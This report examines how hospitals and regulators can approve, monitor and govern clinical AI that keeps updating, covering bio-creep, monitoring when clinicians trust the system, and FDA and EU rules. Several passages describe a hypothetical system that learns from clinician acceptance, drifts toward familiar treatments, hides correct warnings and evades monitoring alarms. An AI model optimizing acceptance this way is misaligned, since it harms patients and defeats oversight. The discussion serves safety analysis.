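Whatever safeguards an algorithm contains, someone still has to decide when a changed system may advise on patients, and notice if it gets worse.

### Continuous updates or reviewed batches

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) distinguishes three ways to update a model. In conventional updating, developers make occasional changes, often after someone reports a problem. In dynamic updating, they monitor performance constantly but still make each change separately. In continuous updating, new data continually feed back into the model. A basic bandit updates continuously, since it revises its estimates after every acceptance or override.

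A system that updates after every response can adapt quickly, but each version is replaced before anyone can test it. If updates are made in reviewed batches instead, the system keeps collecting responses, but its method of choosing recommendations stays fixed until reviewers have tested a new version. It can still explore between updates by showing some options with fixed probabilities.

The right batch length depends on how long outcomes take to appear. If the outcome is hospital admission within 90 days and reviewers want results for three months of patients, they have to wait about six months. This delay can harm patients or protect them. In the earlier invented example, showing B instead of A helps ten more patients in every hundred. At a hospital with 1,000 such patients a month, about 100 patients miss that benefit for each month spent reviewing a switch from A to B. If the proposed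 switch is from B to A, each month of review keeps the benefit for about 100 patients.

Reviewers can also test a new version silently, by running it on live cases without showing clinicians its output. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting this way because it can reveal technical faults before they affect care. The paper adds that a silent test can't establish how the output would change clinicians' decisions. For a system that learns preferences, a silent test would show how often the new version's advice differs from the old version's, but not whether patients would benefit.

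### How acceptable changes add up

Testing every version doesn't help much if reviewers compare it with the wrong baseline. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting manufacturers update AI software without a new review if they followed a procedure the agency had approved in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the requirements for such a procedure.

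They judged models that detect a condition by sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition that the model detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it that the model clears). They counted a new version as acceptable if it was better than the old one on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on the other. The margin in their simulations was 5 percentage points.

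Accepting a small loss of specificity is reasonable for a single update, since a gain in sensitivity may be worth it. Over many updates, though, the losses can add up. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures swapped at each update. Every update was acceptable, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the same problem, which can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

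In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

| Approval rule | Steady decline | Ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version forever | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the version in use | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
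| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing updates only with the version in use allowed bio-creep, and comparing them only with the first version let later versions lose much of what earlier updates had gained. Only the last rule did well in both simulations.

Feng and colleagues designed that rule to limit mistakes over a long series of tests. It compares a candidate with the approved versions from oldest to newest and rejects it at the first failure. Each test also uses part of a shared allowance for error, and that part becomes available again once the test is no longer recent. A bad approval is the approval of a version that is unacceptable compared with any approved predecessor. With the simulation settings, the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds is at most 0.2.

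A second rule gains extra allowance whenever a version is clearly better than the last benchmark. Even this rule was slower to approve large improvements than the simple rule, which compares each proposal only with the version in use. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version, average sensitivity over the run was 75.7%, compared with 77.1% for the simple rule.

The guarantee assumes that patients and data stay much the same. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing, the first rule ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the original version would have had a sensitivity of 77.3%. The rules also cannot control errors indefinitely without holding back good updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule between reviews.

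#### Bio-creep in a system that learns preferences

These rules cover software that regulators judge by its accuracy, not software that recommends treatment, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Suppose a system starts by always recommending B, and clinicians accept 50% of its recommendations and 60% of patients benefit. Each update shifts a tenth of all recommendations from B to A, which raises acceptance by 3 percentage points and lowers benefit by 1 percentage point.

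If reviewers measure acceptance and benefit with a margin of 5 points, every update is acceptable compared with the previous version. But after ten updates, the system recommends only A and 50% of patients benefit. Comparing each version with all its predecessors would stop the decline after the fifth update, when 55% of patients benefit.

A stricter policy would not let higher acceptance make up for any loss of benefit. This is the right principle, but it is hard to enforce for small changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 59%, reviewers would need outcomes for about 38,000 patients on each version. Comparing new versions with a much older one is more practical because the accumulated difference is larger and easier to detect.

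#### Approval when conditions change

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a method for approving updates when patients and practices change over time. The method runs several approval rules side by side, ranging from very cautious to almost automatic, and gives more weight to those that have worked well so far. The system can also decline to make a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty. Feng proves that the average error exceeds this penalty by no more than a chosen margin, provided conditions don't change too much at once.

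In a test on ten years of intensive-care records, the error score of a model that was never updated rose from 0.08 to 0.10, while the method kept the average score at about 0.08. However, the method needs the true outcome for every patient in the monitoring data. It excludes software that predicts the effect of a treatment, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment. It also assumes that the harm from giving no output is known and tolerable, which is a poor assumption for a severe-allergy warning.

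### Monitoring when clinicians trust the system

Monitoring has to catch the problems that approval misses, which is difficult when a model's predictions prompt treatment that changes the outcomes. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) propose monitoring only the patients who get standard care and no extra treatment. Their method adds up the differences between expected and observed outcomes and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

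They simulated three levels of clinician trust:

- **No trust.** Treatment has nothing to do with the model's prediction.
- **Calibrated trust.** The chance of treatment equals the predicted risk, so clinicians treat 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30%.
- **Over-trust.** Clinicians treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it.

Partway through, the true risks changed and the model became inaccurate. When the change was largest among both the lowest-risk and highest-risk patients, trust had little effect on when the alarm came. But when the change was concentrated among high-risk patients, trust delayed the alarm substantially, because clinicians were treating most of the patients whose outcomes would have revealed the problem.

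Suppose a hospital sees 100 high-risk patients a month. If clinicians treat half of them regardless of the prediction, 50 untreated patients a month remain for monitoring. If clinicians trust the model and treat 95, only five remain, and it takes ten months to collect the same amount of evidence.

A bandit rewarded for acceptance could make this problem worse. As it gets better at giving advice that clinicians accept, fewer patients remain for estimating what would have happened without that advice.

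Retraining also delayed alarms in the simulations. After a large change in risk, the median alarm came 80 patients later if the model kept retraining. After a small change, an alarm occurred in fewer than half of the runs, often because the model had already corrected itself. That is a good result for a model that learns from outcomes, but a bandit that learns from acceptance corrects only its estimates of acceptance. If a hospital monitored how well the bandit predicted acceptance, an alarm might never occur, even as patients did worse.

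The method requires developers to use separate data for retraining and monitoring. Clinicians may base treatment on unrecorded information, but only if the resulting bias stays constant. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, clinicians began to rely more on such information just as the model went wrong, and the chance of detecting the problem dropped by 30%. Where passive monitoring is too weak, Feng and colleagues mention the option of withholding recommendations for some randomly chosen patients, if this is ethical.

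### What to monitor besides the override rate

Other measures can help to show whether a falling override rate reflects better advice or the suppression of correct advice.

| What to track | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Outcomes of all patients to whom the advice could apply, whether or not it appeared | Harm from bad advice and from missing advice |
| Advice that the system has stopped giving | Suppression of correct but unpopular recommendations |
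| Differences in the advice that clinicians receive | A warning hidden from one doctor, or different treatment advice for similar patients |
| Advice and outcomes by patient group | Unequal care that the system has learned from clinicians |

Missing advice is the hardest of these to notice. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that clinicians tend to take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe, which they call AI omission trust. They give the example of software that detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. When it misses one, a radiologist who trusts it may look less carefully and miss the nodule too, and the record will show only the radiologist's oversight. The usual remedy for automation bias is to ask clinicians to commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's, but this doesn't help if nothing prompts them to make one.

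Karraz and Shahin hypothesize this but have not measured the effect. If they are right, hiding a warning could be worse than never having had one, because doctors used to seeing it may assume the software has checked.

Reviewers can find missing advice by running the original version of the system silently alongside the current one. In an invented example, the original version would have shown a kidney warning to 400 patients in a month, while the current version showed it to 40 of them. Reviewers could examine a random 50 of the other 360. If 15 of those 50 needed a change of treatment, the current version is probably failing to show a useful warning for more than 100 patients a month.

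Comparing clinicians by their patients' outcomes is unreliable, because each clinician sees few relevant cases and some see sicker patients. A hospital could more easily compare the advice itself by running the same few hundred test patients through every clinician's version of the system. Differences in layout or level of detail would be harmless, but the hospital should investigate if a severe-allergy warning appeared for 49 doctors but not for the 50th.

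### When users don't know what changed

Clinicians learn from experience when to rely on a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley uses "update opacity" to mean that users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behavior. In one of his examples, a doctor enters the details of two essentially identical patients, one before an update and one after it, and gets two different diagnoses, the second of which isn't necessarily better.

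In another example, two hospitals update their copies of the same system separately, and a doctor who works at both gets different diagnoses for similar patients. A system that learns each clinician's preferences could cause the same problem within a single ward. Two doctors discussing the same patient might each get advice that supports their own view, without knowing that the software had adapted to them.

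Developers can measure how much of the old version's correct behavior survives an update. One existing measure, backwards trust compatibility, is the share of patients the old version classified correctly that the new version also classifies correctly. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, propose a version for models that rank patients by risk. It looks at pairs in which one patient had the outcome and the other did not:

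compatibility = pairs that both versions rank correctly / pairs that the old version ranks correctly.

In one example with 11 patients, the old version ranks 26 of 30 pairs correctly and the new one 28. But the new version wrongly ranks one of the 26 pairs that the old version ranked correctly, so its compatibility is 25/26. A clinician who had learned to trust the system on such patients could accept a wrong ranking.

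High accuracy doesn't guarantee high compatibility. If the old version has an AUC of 0.80 and the new one 0.85, compatibility can be as low as (0.80 + 0.85 − 1)/0.80, or 81%. The new version could then misrank nearly a fifth of the pairs that the old one ranked correctly. Ötles and colleagues therefore train the new version to minimize a weighted sum of penalties for inaccurate predictions and incompatibility. On intensive-care data, this raised compatibility by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035) compared with standard ways of choosing an update, without a significant loss of AUC.

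The measure doesn't penalize a new version for correcting old mistakes, so it suits a system that needs to improve. But it requires a reliable record of which answers were correct. If developers counted a recommendation as correct whenever clinicians accepted it, the measure would penalize updates that depart from clinicians' habits.

Hatherley also discusses explaining how an update changed the output and providing reports, which developers revise with each version. He concludes that all of these strategies, including compatibility, have significant limitations or risks. Reports are at least feasible when updates are made in reviewed batches, since a hospital can tell its staff about four changes a year but not about a change after every click.

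### US rules

Whether the FDA would review a system that learns clinicians' preferences depends first on whether the software counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current version of which dates from January 29, explains the exemption for some decision-support software. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
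- It works with medical information such as diagnoses, single laboratory results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations, without replacing or directing that judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

Many of the alerts that researchers have tried to filter could meet these criteria. The FDA's examples of exempt software include warnings about drug allergies and interactions, reminders about vaccines and cancer screening, and evidence-based order sets "tailored for a particular condition, disease, or clinician preference". So adapting to a clinician's preference doesn't in itself make software a device. However, the guidance doesn't discuss software that learns those preferences during use, and an exemption for showing allergy warnings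 doesn't clearly extend to software that learns to hide them.

The ventilator prototype would probably be a device if a company sold it, because it analyzes pressure and flow curves, which are patterns from a sensor. The FDA also considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. The agency cites automation bias as a concern, and includes in it failing to act when not prompted.

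The fourth criterion poses a problem for any system that keeps learning. The FDA recommends that software or its labeling describe how developers built and validated the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed. Such a description would soon be out of date for a bandit that changes after every response.

The third criterion could influence how a bandit presents its choices. The FDA accepts lists of options, including lists ranked by priority. Since January 2026 it has also said it won't enforce device requirements on software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington describes this position as softer than the 2022 guidance. A bandit that showed only A when B was also appropriate would not fit this exception. One that listed both with A on top might be exempt, though it could still learn to put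 the familiar option first.

#### Change control plans

For software that does count as a device, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes how the device will change and how the manufacturer will assess the changes, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each significant one, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA published its final guidance in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

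Such a plan could in principle cover preference learning, because the guidance allows for automatic changes and for changes that differ between sites. The manufacturer would need to specify in advance which preferences the system may learn, how far they may alter its advice and which tests each change must pass. A plan to learn whatever clinicians accept would not usefully describe the resulting changes. The findings on bio-creep suggest that the tests should compare each new version with all earlier ones.

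The plans apply only to devices, so a hospital's alert filter could fall outside both the FDA's initial review and its rules on updates. The guidance documents are also not legally binding, although the law behind them is.

Feng noted in December 2020 that the FDA had not approved any continuously evolving software as a medical device. It is unclear whether that has changed. A change control plan may cover only updates that the manufacturer trains and tests before release, so a device with such a plan doesn't necessarily learn during use.

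### Rules in the European Union and elsewhere

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the input for future operations, and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

This wording fits preference drift well, since a bandit learns from responses to its own recommendations. But the article doesn't mention clinicians' preferences, so a regulator would have to decide whether favoring familiar treatments counts as bias. The article also covers only high-risk systems, which for medical software generally means devices that need an assessment by an outside body.

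The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The Act also has a version of the change control plan. If a provider sets out a learning system's future changes at the first assessment, those changes don't require a new assessment. As in the US, much depends on how precisely the provider has to describe them.

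Regulators in the US, Canada and the UK published joint principles for change control plans in 2023. Under these principles, plans should be focused and bounded, based on evidence and risk, and transparent to users. A short list of permitted preferences would fit the principles better than open-ended learning, but they don't cover clinicians' preferences specifically.

### The American Medical Informatics Association's positions

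The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society, comes closest to addressing the problem as a whole. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* divides human oversight of decision support into four loops:

- In the design loop, clinicians and patients help to develop the system.
- In the clinical loop, clinicians accept, modify or override its output.
- In the governance loop, an organization decides what to deploy and what evidence to require.
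- In the learning loop, people monitor the system, check its accuracy and fairness, manage updates and take responsibility when the model changes.

AMIA considers oversight especially important for adaptive systems. It warns that their performance can drift, biases may emerge or worsen, and decisions may become inconsistent between times and places. It argues that having a clinician check the output is not enough, because clinicians have limited information in each encounter and little training in how algorithms work. It also wants consistent federal law instead of different rules in each state.

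This usefully corrects the common view, which AMIA itself mentions, that decision support carries less risk if a clinician makes the final decision. In a system that learns from acceptance, the clinician's decision is both the safety check and the training data, so a mistaken override can also affect later patients. Without separate people in charge of the learning loop, nobody would check for that effect.

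AMIA doesn't specify how often an organization should review an adaptive system or which changes should need approval. Its positions are proposals to policymakers and don't bind hospitals or manufacturers.
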